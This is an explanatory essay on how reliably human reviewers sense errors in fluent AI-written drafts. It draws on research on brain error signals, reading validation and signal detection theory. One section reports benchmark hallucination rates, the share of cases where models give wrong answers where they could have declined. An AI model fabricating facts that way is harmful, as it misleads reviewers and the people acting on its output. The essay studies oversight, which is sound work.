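# How reliable a human reviewer's gut sense of error is when checking fluent AI output

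## What a gut error signal is and what is expected of reviewers

Organisations that use AI systems to draft reports, contracts, code or medical notes usually ask a person, known in AI policy as the human in the loop, to read the draft before anyone acts on it. Some of this work is mechanical, such as opening a cited source or redoing a sum. But checking every sentence this way would take about as much work as writing the draft, so in practice the arrangement relies on reviewers sensing that something is off as they read and stopping there to check.

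A gut error signal is unease, hesitation, or a response of the body or brain to an error that comes before the person can give a reason for it. Sometimes it is no more than reading a sentence twice. Whether anyone should rely on it depends on how often it occurs when there is an error and how often it occurs when there isn't.

### From knowing something to checking it

An unease that the reviewer never mentions does nothing for the draft, and neither does one that nobody follows up. For a gut error signal to be of use, six things have to happen:

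1. The reviewer has the knowledge that the error conflicts with.
2. The reviewer's mind registers the mismatch, consciously or not.
3. The reviewer feels something as a result.
4. The reviewer takes the feeling to be about the text, and not about the late hour or a dull subject.
5. The reviewer reports it, if only by marking the passage.
6. Somebody checks.

If any step fails, the error gets through. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, given that the steps before it had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 53 percent of the time. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and some steps surely do worse than others, but the arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about any single finding. An experiment could show beyond doubt that brains react to false sentences without showing how many errors a reviewer stops.

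*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the process more coarsely, into monitoring and intervention. Within monitoring, it distinguishes whether the cues to a problem are accessible, observable and timely from whether the person can notice them and tell them apart. Poor attention, motivation or training can impair the person's ability to notice cues. The distinction is useful because training may make a reviewer better at noticing cues but cannot supply cues that the output lacks.

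Suppose a transport planner with fifteen years at the city is reviewing a two-page briefing that an AI system wrote for the city council on whether to extend its bus lanes. The briefing reads well and nearly all of it is right, but it contains three errors.

- Error A contradicts something the planner knows well. The briefing gives 2021 as the year the city's first bus lane opened. The planner was at the opening, in 2017.
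- Error B is a plausible false figure. According to the briefing, a similar scheme abroad cut journey times by 14 percent. The real figure is 6 percent. The planner has never read about that scheme, and 14 percent is the sort of number such schemes report.
- Error C is an invalid inference to a believable conclusion. The briefing argues that well-enforced bus lanes always cut delays, that delays on Harbour Road fell after its lane opened, and that the Harbour Road lane must therefore be well enforced. The planner thinks it is, and may be right. But the conclusion does not follow, since delays could have fallen because some roadworks ended.

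Error A has the best chance of getting through all six steps. Error B fails at the start because the planner knows nothing that could conflict with the figure. The planner might still distrust it because it is unsourced, but would then distrust the true figures in the briefing just as much. Error C is harder to place. The planner could spot the fallacy if someone set out the argument in three lines, but the conclusion itself gives no reason to stop.

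### Whether being wrong feels like anything

One view is that hoping for a feeling of error is confused. In *Being Wrong* (2010), the journalist Kathryn Schulz observed that discovering an error can be shocking, embarrassing or funny, but that being wrong without knowing it "feels like being right." Schulz compares this condition, called error blindness, to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. The argument is almost a grammatical one, since people can say that they were wrong but cannot sincerely call a present belief false, because recognising it as false means they no longer believe it.

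This argument is logically hard to fault, but it applies only to beliefs that a person already holds. The planner reads the sentence about 2021 before believing it, and in that interval the sentence could conflict with the planner's memory of 2017. Schulz also grants that people are sometimes plagued by doubt about the right answer, which is different from both knowing about an error and being oblivious to it.

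How well people can sense their own errors depends on the kind of error. Researchers who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. In a slip, the person knows the right answer but goes wrong anyway, like a fluent speller who types "form" for "from". In a mistake, the person doesn't know the right answer, like someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. (Schulz quotes a more technical definition, in which a mistake is faulty judgement or inference in choosing a goal or the means to it, even if the action then goes to plan.) Error blindness applies fully to mistakes, but in a slip the person's knowledge of the right answer can conflict with the wrong one.

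The distinction between slips and mistakes also applies to the reviewer's own failures. A planner who lets Error A through has slipped, but letting Error B through is a mistake that looking up the figure would have prevented and extra alertness would not. Letting Error C through is probably closer to a slip if the planner knows how to test an argument but did not test this one.

The opposing hope is that people do get a faint signal and could learn to heed it. The best-known statement of this view is *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk. Yudkowsky describes an online chat in which someone asked for advice on behalf of a friend. The friend had sudden chest pains and called an ambulance, but the paramedics said it was nothing and left, and now the pain was getting worse. This confused Yudkowsky, who had read that ambulance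 crews had to take every such caller to hospital for fear of lawsuits. But Yudkowsky also remembered doctors who had stayed calm about symptoms that seemed alarming, and so replied that if the paramedics saw no problem there probably was none, though this explanation "still felt a little forced". The person later reported that the friend had made the whole thing up.

Yudkowsky's lesson is that he had all the information and the feeling too, but explained the feeling away. In terms of the chain, he had the knowledge, the mismatch and the feeling, but failed at the fourth step because he took the feeling as a sign that his explanation was incomplete, when it was a sign that the story was false. The essay describes the feeling as a quiet strain at the back of the mind, though an alarm siren would have been more useful. It doesn't present noticing confusion as an easy skill. It cites work by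 Gilbert and colleagues (1993) suggesting that understanding a claim includes believing it at first, which, if right, leaves little gap between reading a sentence and accepting it. Members of the same online community later tried to train themselves to notice confusion, and one wrote up a self-experiment in 2014.

The chest-pain story is thin evidence. It is one incident, which Yudkowsky admits to remembering imprecisely, and he already knew the outcome when he told it. In the first comment under the essay, a reader made the more damaging objection that people remember the times they ignored a bad feeling and it proved right, but forget the times it proved wrong. The commenter added that the same quiet strain leads some people to expect the worst all the time, and that they are occasionally right.

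### What people now ask of the human in the loop

Recent writing about AI oversight has inherited both positions. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth starts with industrial control rooms, where instruments sometimes mislead. Hallsworth argues that disaster is prevented there by a supervisor who knows this and whose intuition picks up inconsistent readings before any alarm sounds. "Arguably, that ability is the main value" of having a human in the loop, Hallsworth writes. The example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that alarms reporting an American nuclear attack were false.

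Petrov's case is striking, but it is also a selected one. Hallsworth's own examples of misleading instruments include two disasters that happened with humans in the loop. At the Texas City refinery in 2005, a tower overfilled while faulty indicators showed the wrong level. On the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, people misread ambiguous pressure readings before the explosion.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Hallsworth objects that the Act leaves open whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation to do this. The objection is a little harsh on skills, since Article 26 requires organisations to choose people with the necessary competence and training. But a competent person can still miss a well-written error, and Hallsworth expects AI systems to make this more likely.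 Language models hedge and explain themselves in ways that resemble careful self-examination, which encourages supervisors to relax the intuition they were appointed to use.

Adam Stein takes the bleaker view in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, a *Breakthrough Journal* essay that credits ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM as co-writers. Stein writes about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, which has spread from cockpits and clinics to people asking a chatbot about a contract clause. These users may not know what a good answer would look like. Worse, they may not realise that anything has gone wrong: "Nothing feels wrong, so nothing triggers review."

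Hallsworth and Stein disagree less than those two sentences suggest, because Hallsworth is describing an expert supervisor and Stein is mostly describing someone who lacks the relevant expertise. Stein accepts that expertise gives some protection, since a physician can usually tell when a recommendation is clinically implausible. The planner is in both positions within two pages, as an expert on the city's own bus lanes and an outsider on the scheme abroad. The remaining dispute is over how well an expert's signal works when the machine is fluent and usually correct. Stein's examples give some reason for doubt, since they include physicians who changed correct diagnoses to incorrect ones after consulting a decision-support system.

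### Hits, false alarms and where to draw the line

Answering the objection under Yudkowsky's essay requires a reviewer's hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer flags, and false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs the reviewer flags. Neither can be calculated from remembered successes. Both are needed because a planner who marks every sentence in the briefing has a perfect hit rate, but the marks don't help anyone find the errors.

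Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks of this kind, turns the two rates into two further quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, written c, is how much doubt the reviewer needs before flagging. In the plain picture given in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), d′ is the size of the difference an overseer can see between bad work and good, and c marks the point at which the overseer starts rejecting. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people correcting AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

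d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A reviewer who flags right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however many errors they catch. The value of c is positive for reviewers who are reluctant to flag outputs and negative for those who flag them readily. In these terms, Yudkowsky's ideal of being "more confused by fiction than by reality" means having a d′ above zero.

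Separating the two matters because they call for different remedies. A reviewer may start catching more errors by seeing them better or merely by becoming more suspicious, but greater suspicion also brings more false alarms. Counting correct decisions can hide the difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI decision aids because it tends to record how accurate people are and how often they agree with the machine, and so misses shifts in how much evidence they demand.

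The right amount of suspicion depends on how common errors are and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral leaning works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a leaning toward accepting the AI's advice works better when the AI is more accurate. So a reviewer needs some idea of how often the AI is wrong.

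### How often current models answer wrongly instead of declining

Error B offers the fewest cues for a gut feeling. A model makes this kind of error when it lacks a fact and supplies one anyway. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this tendency. Models can answer or decline its factual questions, which cover fields such as law, health, business and software. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

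The rates vary widely between models. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 percent, both at maximum effort. About three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra at 50 percent each, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and its Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent. The rates also vary with the effort setting. Carbon scored 11 percent at high effort, but the benchmark's own page lists it at 4 percent at medium effort.

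Readers can easily mistake these percentages for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model on the test, answers 79 percent of the questions correctly at maximum effort and has a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so about 12 percent of its responses must be wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, gets 58 percent right and, by similar arithmetic, a little under 5 percent wrong. Someone who saw only the plainly right and plainly wrong answers would find about one in eight of Fable's wrong and about one in fourteen of Carbon's, but Carbon also leaves far more questions without a full answer.

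None of this shows what share of the sentences in an ordinary briefing are false. The questions are difficult and test what a model has stored. A system that can search the web has other ways to find a figure, although *AA-Omniscience* (2025) cautions that a model still has to know what to search for. The rates are probably falling. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* reported rates of 81 percent for GPT-5 at high effort and 64 percent for Grok 4, each of which got only 39 percent of the questions right. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new rates are not strictly comparable. The planner's chance of meeting an Error B depends heavily on which model wrote the briefing and at what setting, but the 14 percent looks the same on the page whatever the model or setting.

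## Whether the brain registers errors before the person knows of them

Pre-conscious detection means registering an error before, or without, being able to report it. The best-known evidence for it comes from recordings of brain activity. Within a tenth of a second after someone presses a wrong key, the brain produces a stronger response than it does after a right one. For about a decade, most researchers believed that this happened whether or not the person noticed the error. If they were right, the mind could register a mismatch, the second step in the chain, without the person knowing, and reviewers might only need to learn to heed a signal they already had.

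### How researchers record the response

The person wears a cap of electrodes, often 64, and does a simple task quickly, such as pressing a key to show which letter has appeared. The recording of a single response is mostly noise, so researchers line up the recordings of all the person's wrong responses at the moment of the key press, average them, and compare the result with the same average for right responses. The average describes the errors as a group, not any particular one. The usual standard is at least six errors per person, according to Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*.

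Scalp voltage differs in two ways after wrong and right responses. The error-related negativity (ERN) is a dip over the front and centre of the scalp that peaks about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response, and a smaller dip follows right responses. The error positivity (Pe) is a slower rise further back on the scalp that is strongest about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a wrong response and doesn't follow right responses.

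The ERN begins too early to depend on seeing or feeling what the hand has done. The brain must be working from its own record of the movement it has ordered, but theories differ on what the ERN then reflects. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, describe three of them:

- The ERN reflects a mismatch between the response the person intended and the one they made.
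- It is a learning signal, produced when an action turns out worse than expected.
- It reflects a conflict between the wrong response and the right one, which the brain starts to prepare as it finishes processing what the person saw.

All three theories require the brain to have some representation of the right response. The Pe is more closely connected to awareness. Many researchers think it reflects the accumulating evidence of an error, and *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* (Kirschner, Humann and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which the Pe's onset tracked the moment when people signalled that they had made a mistake.

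### Errors that people did not notice

People usually notice when they press the wrong button, which makes buttons a poor way to study unnoticed errors. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, used eye movements instead. Twelve female students had to look away from a cue that suddenly appeared on a screen. The eyes tend to jump towards such a cue by reflex and then swing back. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people looked the wrong way on 19 percent of trials and noticed only half of those errors. After each trial, the students pressed a button if they thought they had looked towards the cue.

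A sizeable ERN followed the errors whether or not the students had noticed them. The Pe was much larger after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones. People often slow down after an error, but the students did not slow down after errors they hadn't noticed. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that the brain has two monitoring processes and that only the later one, which the Pe reflects, is linked to awareness of the error.

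By 2013, Shalgi and Deouell had counted eleven further studies, some of them their own, in which the ERN was about as large after unnoticed errors as after noticed ones. Two brain-imaging studies had similar results. The finding was striking because it implied that the brain had worked out both what the person should have done and what they had done, without the person noticing the error.

### Half-noticed errors and the betting experiment

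But six other studies found a larger ERN after noticed errors, and three more fitted that pattern without testing it directly. The studies that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. In five of them, the ERN was somewhat larger after noticed errors, though not reliably. When Orr and Hester pooled brain scans from 56 people, they found a difference that had been missing from one of the original studies. But small samples cannot explain the important result in most of these studies, that unnoticed errors produced a larger ERN than correct responses did.

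A second explanation is that participants partly noticed many of the "unnoticed" errors. A participant may have a vague feeling of having gone wrong but report an error only when fairly sure. The experimenter then counts these half-noticed errors as unnoticed, so the ERN they produce is attributed to unnoticed errors. Some methods encourage this by asking participants to press a button only if they notice an error, as in the eye-movement experiment, so that doing nothing counts as not noticing. Kirschner and colleagues warn that such a button may bias people towards not reporting, especially when the next trial follows quickly.

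Shalgi and Deouell (2012) used bets to separate errors people didn't notice from errors they were reluctant to report. On each trial, participants made a quick choice, judged whether it was right, and staked money on that judgement. When they made an error and bet heavily that it was one, a large error-related negativity (ERN) followed. When they made an error but bet heavily that they were right, the response was no different from the one after right answers. Low bets went with an intermediate response, whether the answer was right or wrong and whatever the participant had said about it. The larger ERN after "unnoticed" errors therefore disappeared when the experimenters kept only the errors that people confidently denied.

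Signal detection theory, which the previous section applied to a reviewer's flags, also explains this result. The signal is the person's internal evidence of having made an error, and the criterion is how much of it they need before they report one. As an invented example, suppose the evidence averages 0 after right responses and 2 after wrong ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who reports an error whenever the evidence passes 1 will report 84 percent of their errors, and the evidence on the unreported ones will average about 0.5. Someone who waits until it passes 2 will report only half, and the evidence on the unreported half will average 1.2. An experimenter examining the second person's "unnoticed" errors would find a clear error signal in them, even though both people's brains are equally good at telling errors from right responses. High bets help because people tend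 to bet heavily when the evidence is far from their criterion.

Some evidence doesn't fit this account. By the same arithmetic, the errors a person reports should carry more evidence when the criterion is stricter, about 2.8 on average against 2.3. Steinhauser and Yeung tested this by paying people to report errors either freely or only when very sure. With the strict criterion, the ERN was larger for reported errors than for unreported ones, as expected. But the ERN for reported errors was the same size under both criteria. Shalgi and Deouell admit that this is hard to reconcile with their own results. They also found no systematic difference in design that would have made people more reluctant to report errors in one side's studies than in the other's.

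The confident denials are also hard to interpret for a reason that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues raised in 2001 about an older experiment with faint letters. Participants in that experiment also showed only a small ERN after errors they were sure were right answers. But if a participant misread an S as an H and pressed the key for H, the error was a mistake in reading, not a slip in pressing the key. The brain had no right answer to compare with the key press, so the small ERN was no evidence that the brain fails to register slips the person doesn't notice. Shalgi and Deouell used clearly visible objects, which makes misreading less likely, but a blink at the wrong moment would have the same effect. Their clearest result also comes only from high bets by participants who were confident in general.

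The betting experiment undermines the standard evidence for pre-conscious detection but does not show that it never happens. In 2013, Charles and colleagues found a trace of it in another form. They hid stimuli so well that participants could not consciously see them, yet participants could still guess better than chance whether they had responded wrongly. No ERN accompanied these guesses. A 2020 review by Kirschner and colleagues found that studies of the ERN still disagreed. If the criterion explanation is broadly right, it is arguably better news for reviewers than the older view, because people can decide to report weaker doubts but cannot consult their own ERN.

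### Knowing of an error without knowing the right answer

That dispute is about whether the ERN can occur without awareness. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested whether awareness can occur without the ERN. Participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys according to the middle one. The other six letters were identical and always belonged to a different key, and participants knew that pressing that key was always an error. On a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants then had no way to know which key was right, but anyone who pressed the key for the surrounding letters could know that it was wrong.

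Of the 33 participants, 21 were good at detecting their errors when they could not see the middle letter. They reported 81.6 percent of these errors on average, close to the 84 percent they reported when they could see it. Their recordings showed a Pe of about 2.4 microvolts (millionths of a volt) but no ERN distinguishable from zero. People can therefore become aware of an error without the early signal, by applying a rule to what they have just done.

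The ERN's absence is a little less certain than the paper's title suggests. No response could be correct when the middle letter was missing, so Dumsky and colleagues compared these responses with correct ones from trials on which the letter had been visible for 133 milliseconds. When they used 250-millisecond trials instead, they found a significant difference, which they attributed to a difference between the two sets of correct responses. The test of whether the ERN and the Pe behaved differently across conditions also narrowly missed statistical significance.

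The other 12 participants reported few or none of these errors, although they caught errors about as well as everyone else when the middle letter was visible. Their Pe was smaller, which suggests that they had gathered less evidence of an error rather than simply setting a stricter criterion for reporting one. Perhaps they failed to notice which key they had pressed or forgot to apply the rule, but 12 people are too few to settle the question.

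The experiment shows how a reviewer might catch a false figure without knowing the true one. If the briefing had said that the scheme abroad cut journey times by 140 percent, the planner could have rejected the figure at once, because a journey time cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The planner cannot reject 14 percent in the same way, because it breaks no rule that they know.

### Typists who slow down after errors they deny

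Typing provides a better example of people's behaviour responding to errors that their judgement misses. In 2010 Logan and Crump had skilled typists type words while a computer corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* (2016) recounts that the typists relied on the screen when they had to say whether they had made an error, so they took the credit for corrected words and the blame for inserted errors. However, their typing slowed down after their real errors but not after the inserted ones.

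The typists slowed after errors they denied and kept their pace after errors they accepted. A strict reporting criterion cannot easily explain this. If typists reported only the errors for which they had strong evidence, they should have slowed more after the errors they reported than after those they did not. Logan and Crump inferred that typists detect errors in two ways, one that depends on the keystrokes and one that depends on the screen.

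It is harder to tell whether the typists were ever unaware of their real errors. They may have felt a key go wrong, looked up, seen the correct word and decided the feeling was wrong. That would resemble Yudkowsky's chest-pain story, in which he had the feeling and explained it away. Slowing is also a rough measure, because it may reflect caution or just disruption from an unexpected event. Niessen and colleagues say the evidence is inconsistent on whether awareness increases slowing. In the eye-movement experiment, the students didn't slow at all after unnoticed errors.

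More recent evidence comes from typists who corrected errors and then said they had made none. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected nearly 15,000 typing errors. Participants heard a word, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then reported whether they had made an error. The researchers stressed in the instructions that a corrected error still counted. In the first of two studies, participants reported no error on 19 percent of the trials on which they had used the backspace key.

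In the second study, participants had to type out "yes" or "no", so that pressing a wrong button could not produce a false denial. If they had used the backspace but reported no error, they also had to say whether they had tried to correct anything. The share of unreported corrections fell to 10 percent, or 394 trials, and on 241 of those the typist still answered no to the second question. Pinet and Nozari considered whether the typists had forgotten their corrections. People usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle of words, but the unreported corrections did not.

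These figures are suggestive, but the typists also reported corrections they hadn't made. On 825 trials they claimed to have attempted a correction when they hadn't pressed backspace. The study also had no equivalent of a bet, so some of the denials may have come from people who were partly aware of their errors. Even so, typists can evidently fix a slip without being able to describe it accurately a second later. This matters for a reviewer, who has to report the doubt, but hardly matters for an editor fixing their own typing.

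### Why these signals do not carry over to reading

In the typing experiment, the typist's own keystrokes distinguished real errors from inserted ones. A reviewer of AI output has only the text on the screen. The planner didn't type or choose the sentence about 2021, or prepare an alternative to it. The early signals in these experiments follow a person's own action, and reading a sentence involves no comparable action that could be wrong.

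Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also cite a 1994 experiment in which an ERN followed slips but not mistakes, and Shalgi and Deouell discuss only slips. So even if reading did produce some version of the ERN, it might follow Error A but not Error B, because the planner has no real figure to compare with the 14 percent.

People may check their own speech by the same means as they check other people's. The psychologist Willem Levelt proposed roughly that speakers understand what they are saying, or are about to say, much as a listener would, and compare it with what they meant. If so, a reader could check a briefing in the same way. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, describes this kind of checking as conscious and deliberate. It takes attention and draws on whatever the person knows. Nozari argues that speakers also monitor themselves in less conscious ways, using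 information from inside the system that produces their speech. A listener has no connection to the system that produced someone else's words, so a reviewer can use the effortful kind of checking but not the automatic kind.

Approval may be an exception. Clicking "accept" is an action, so an "oops" might well follow if the planner approved the wrong date. That would be a reason to let reviewers undo a decision, though it would not help with Error B.

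Researchers have also recorded brain activity in people watching someone else make an error. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (2017), a review of such work, reports a dip in voltage in the observer about 230 to 250 milliseconds after the other person's error, and somewhat earlier in certain tasks. Some studies also find a later rise that resembles the Pe. These studies are closer to a reviewer's situation, because the observer has not pressed anything. But the dip usually comes later than the ERN, and the review likens it to the response people show to feedback on their own performance.

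This response seems to depend on what the observer expected. *Slip or fallacy?* (2023), a study of pianists' responses to wrong notes, cites evidence from the same laboratory that surprise can fully account for an apparent response to error. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (2025), a brain-imaging study, a cue led participants to expect a particular action from their partner, and the researchers interpreted the brain activity that followed errors as a general signal that an expectation had been violated. Such a signal would help the planner with the bus lane's opening date, but it would not respond to the 14 percent, which is about what the planner would have guessed. It would also respond to any surprising true figure.

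A small experiment by Yin, Li and colleagues (2016), *Neural Bases of Unconscious Error Detection in a Chinese Anagram Solution Task*, comes closest to the case of an unnoticed error in someone else's text. The researchers showed 20 students the jumbled parts of Chinese characters and asked whether the parts could form a real character. In half of the puzzles, they had added or removed a single stroke so that the parts could not form one. The students missed about half of these alterations. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds after a puzzle appeared, missed alterations produced a more negative voltage than intact puzzles, which Yin and colleagues interpret as unconscious detection.

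That interpretation is open to doubt. The voltage was more negative for missed alterations than for caught ones, which is odd if the voltage reflects detection. The students also took no longer to answer when they missed an alteration than when the puzzle was intact. The study did not measure confidence, so students who half noticed a stray stroke but answered yes anyway would count as unaware, as in the experiments that prompted the betting study. The students also already knew how the characters should look, so their position was like the planner's with Error A, not Error B.

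## What sets off a reader's unease

The brain's quick response to a slip (the ERN) follows a person's own action, so it does little for someone only reading. A reader's unease has to start with a conflict between the text and something in the reader's mind. Psychologists who study reading have found that people quickly compare sentences with what they know, even when nobody asks them to. But they use whatever comes to mind, which may be a fact or a prejudice, and sometimes nothing relevant comes to mind.

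### Checking sentences without meaning to

Researchers call this routine check validation. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (Wertgen and Richter, 2020) describes the leading account, the RI-Val model, in which reading consists of three overlapping processes. The words first bring up related memories. The reader then connects the words with those memories and, once the connection is strong enough, checks whether the two are consistent. When the fit is good enough, the reader moves on. The checking can continue after that, so a false sentence often slows reading of the next sentence too.

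On this account, a reader checks a sentence only against the knowledge it brings to mind. If the sentence about 2021 doesn't remind the planner of the opening in 2017, the planner has nothing to compare it with.

In 2009 Richter and colleagues devised a way to show that people can't help checking whether what they read is true. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, because they can't stop themselves from reading the word. In their version, the epistemic Stroop task, participants read simple statements one word at a time and sometimes had to say whether the latest word was spelled correctly. They took longer to answer "yes" when the statement was false, even though its truth had nothing to do with the question. Apparently a false statement creates a tendency to say no, which participants have to overcome to say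 "yes" about the spelling.

Other researchers have found the same delay when the question is about a word's colour, and Gilead and colleagues found it with opinions. Their participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, including one saying that the internet has made people more sociable. They were quicker to answer "yes" when they agreed with the opinion in the sentence. So the delay also occurs when a reader merely disagrees with a statement, even if it isn't false.

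Two earlier studies that used the colour question found delays of only 31 and 24 milliseconds, too short for anyone to notice. These experiments are good evidence for the second step in the chain, in which the mind registers a mismatch, but they don't show whether the reader feels anything.

### False claims that fit the reader's beliefs

Knowledge and belief usually agree, so it is hard to tell which one readers are checking a claim against. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, separated them using disputed issues, such as cannabis legalisation, vegan diets for children and biofuels. For each issue, they wrote a true claim and a false claim for each side. In favour of biofuels, for example, the true claim was that replacing fossil fuels with biomass can reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and the false one that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand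 for fuel. Participants first said which side of each issue they favoured.

In the third of their four experiments, 84 people read 56 such claims at 450 milliseconds a word and said whether the last word was blue. When a claim went against their beliefs, readers took about 63 milliseconds longer to answer "yes" if it was false than if it was true. When a claim fitted their beliefs, the difference was about 8 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant. The fourth experiment repeated the task with 226 people and 40 claims. The difference was about 74 milliseconds for claims that went against the reader's beliefs and about 25 milliseconds for claims that fitted them, and the second was again not significant.

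Ignorance does not obviously explain the result, because participants in the fourth experiment had already taken a multiple-choice test on the fact behind each claim and got three-quarters of the answers right. The facts should have been fresh in their minds when they read the claims. Abendroth and Richter suggest that people's opinions on such issues come to mind more readily than individual facts do, so a claim that agrees with the opinion passes the check before the reader recalls the conflicting fact.

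The experiments do not show that readers register nothing when a false claim suits them. A difference of 25 milliseconds is about as large as the delays that earlier studies counted as real. There is better evidence that the delay is smaller for claims that suit the reader, but even that is not very secure. The test for the overall pattern only just reached significance both times (p = 0.044 and p = 0.034). False claims on issues where the reader had no preference caused a clear delay in the third experiment but not in the fourth. In the third experiment, false claims also slowed "no" answers, which a tendency to say no should not do.

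Abendroth and Richter also asked people directly whether each claim was true. The table shows the hit rates and false-alarm rates from the fourth experiment, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Claims | False claims rejected (hits) | True claims rejected (false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted the reader's beliefs | 53% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Reader had no preference | 60% | 31% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
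| Went against the reader's beliefs | 69% | 38% | 0.80 | −0.10 |

People accepted nearly half of the false claims that suited them, but they were no worse at telling true from false among those claims than among the others. Their criterion shifted instead, so that they needed more reason for doubt before rejecting a claim they liked. They rejected true claims almost twice as often when they disliked them. The first two experiments used the same task and gave much the same result. The values are rough because the calculation pools people and claims of differing difficulty. The result is still more hopeful than the reading delays alone would suggest, because people can change a criterion.

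A planner who likes bus lanes is even less likely to notice Error B, because a 14 percent cut in journey times is welcome as well as plausible. The planner might feel more uneasy reading a true report that a scheme had failed than the false report that one had succeeded.

### What else the check takes into account

The check must depend on context, because people can read fantasy novels without stopping at every dragon. It also depends on who is speaking. Wertgen and Richter wrote short stories in which a character with more or less expertise made a false statement, such as that the Atlantic is the world's largest ocean. When the character had more expertise, readers slowed down more and rated the statement as less plausible.

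An earlier study by Foy and colleagues found the reverse. Its participants read a party guest's claim that there were wolves in the yard, and they read it faster when the guest was sober than when the guest was on drugs. The type of claim probably accounts for the difference. Readers already know that the Pacific is larger than the Atlantic, but they don't know whether there are wolves in the yard. If so, trust in the source would make Error A more jarring, since a reliable source ought to know when the lane opened, and Error B easier to accept.

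Contradictions within a text seem to trigger less unease than contradictions of what the reader knows. Abendroth and Richter describe a study by van Moort and colleagues in which short passages about historical events either contradicted history or didn't fit the preceding sentences. The historical errors slowed readers more and for longer. Misfits with earlier sentences slowed them at first only if the new sentence was also historically false. This is a problem for anyone reviewing a long draft, because a reviewer needs no outside knowledge to catch a figure on page two that disagrees with page one.

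### Moses and the ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and the Moses question, from a 1981 study by Erickson and Mattson, is the standard example.

The RI-Val model attributes this to the reader's "good enough" standard. Moses is also an Old Testament figure with a famous story about water, so the question fits what the reader remembers well enough to pass, whereas a question naming Napoleon would not. A reader can therefore have the right knowledge, be reminded of most of it by the text, and still miss the error. The planner will probably catch a wrong year for an opening they attended, but might not notice that the text names the wrong deputy mayor.

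Errors that readers miss in this way can also replace what they knew. In a study by Fazio and colleagues, which Abendroth and Richter describe, participants answered general-knowledge questions and two weeks later read stories containing some plausible wrong answers. When they retook the test, they sometimes gave the wrong answers from the stories to questions they had previously got right.

Semantic illusions also provide some evidence of pre-conscious detection in ordinary reading. According to Wertgen and Richter, Williams and colleagues found that illusions disrupted people's reading even when the readers didn't detect them. This is closer to a reviewer's situation than the key-press experiments, since the readers were only reading. But some readers may have half noticed the oddity and said nothing, and the disruption doesn't show that they could have reported it.

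### Doubt about an argument

Error C may contain no false sentences, so a reader who checks each sentence against memory won't find it. The reader would have to sense that the conclusion does not follow.

Some psychologists think people can sense when their own answers are wrong. Their favourite example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs five cents. To find out whether people who answer "ten cents" have any inkling that they are wrong, these psychologists look for conflict detection, meaning slower or less confident answers when two intuitive responses to a problem disagree.

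In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) looked for this unease using two other problems with tempting wrong answers. In the first, a psychologist picks Jo at random from a group of 995 women and 5 men. Jo is finishing an engineering degree and likes beer and loud music. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman? The description suggests a man, but the numbers overwhelmingly favour a woman. In the control version, the group had 995 men and 5 women, so the description and the numbers both suggested a man.

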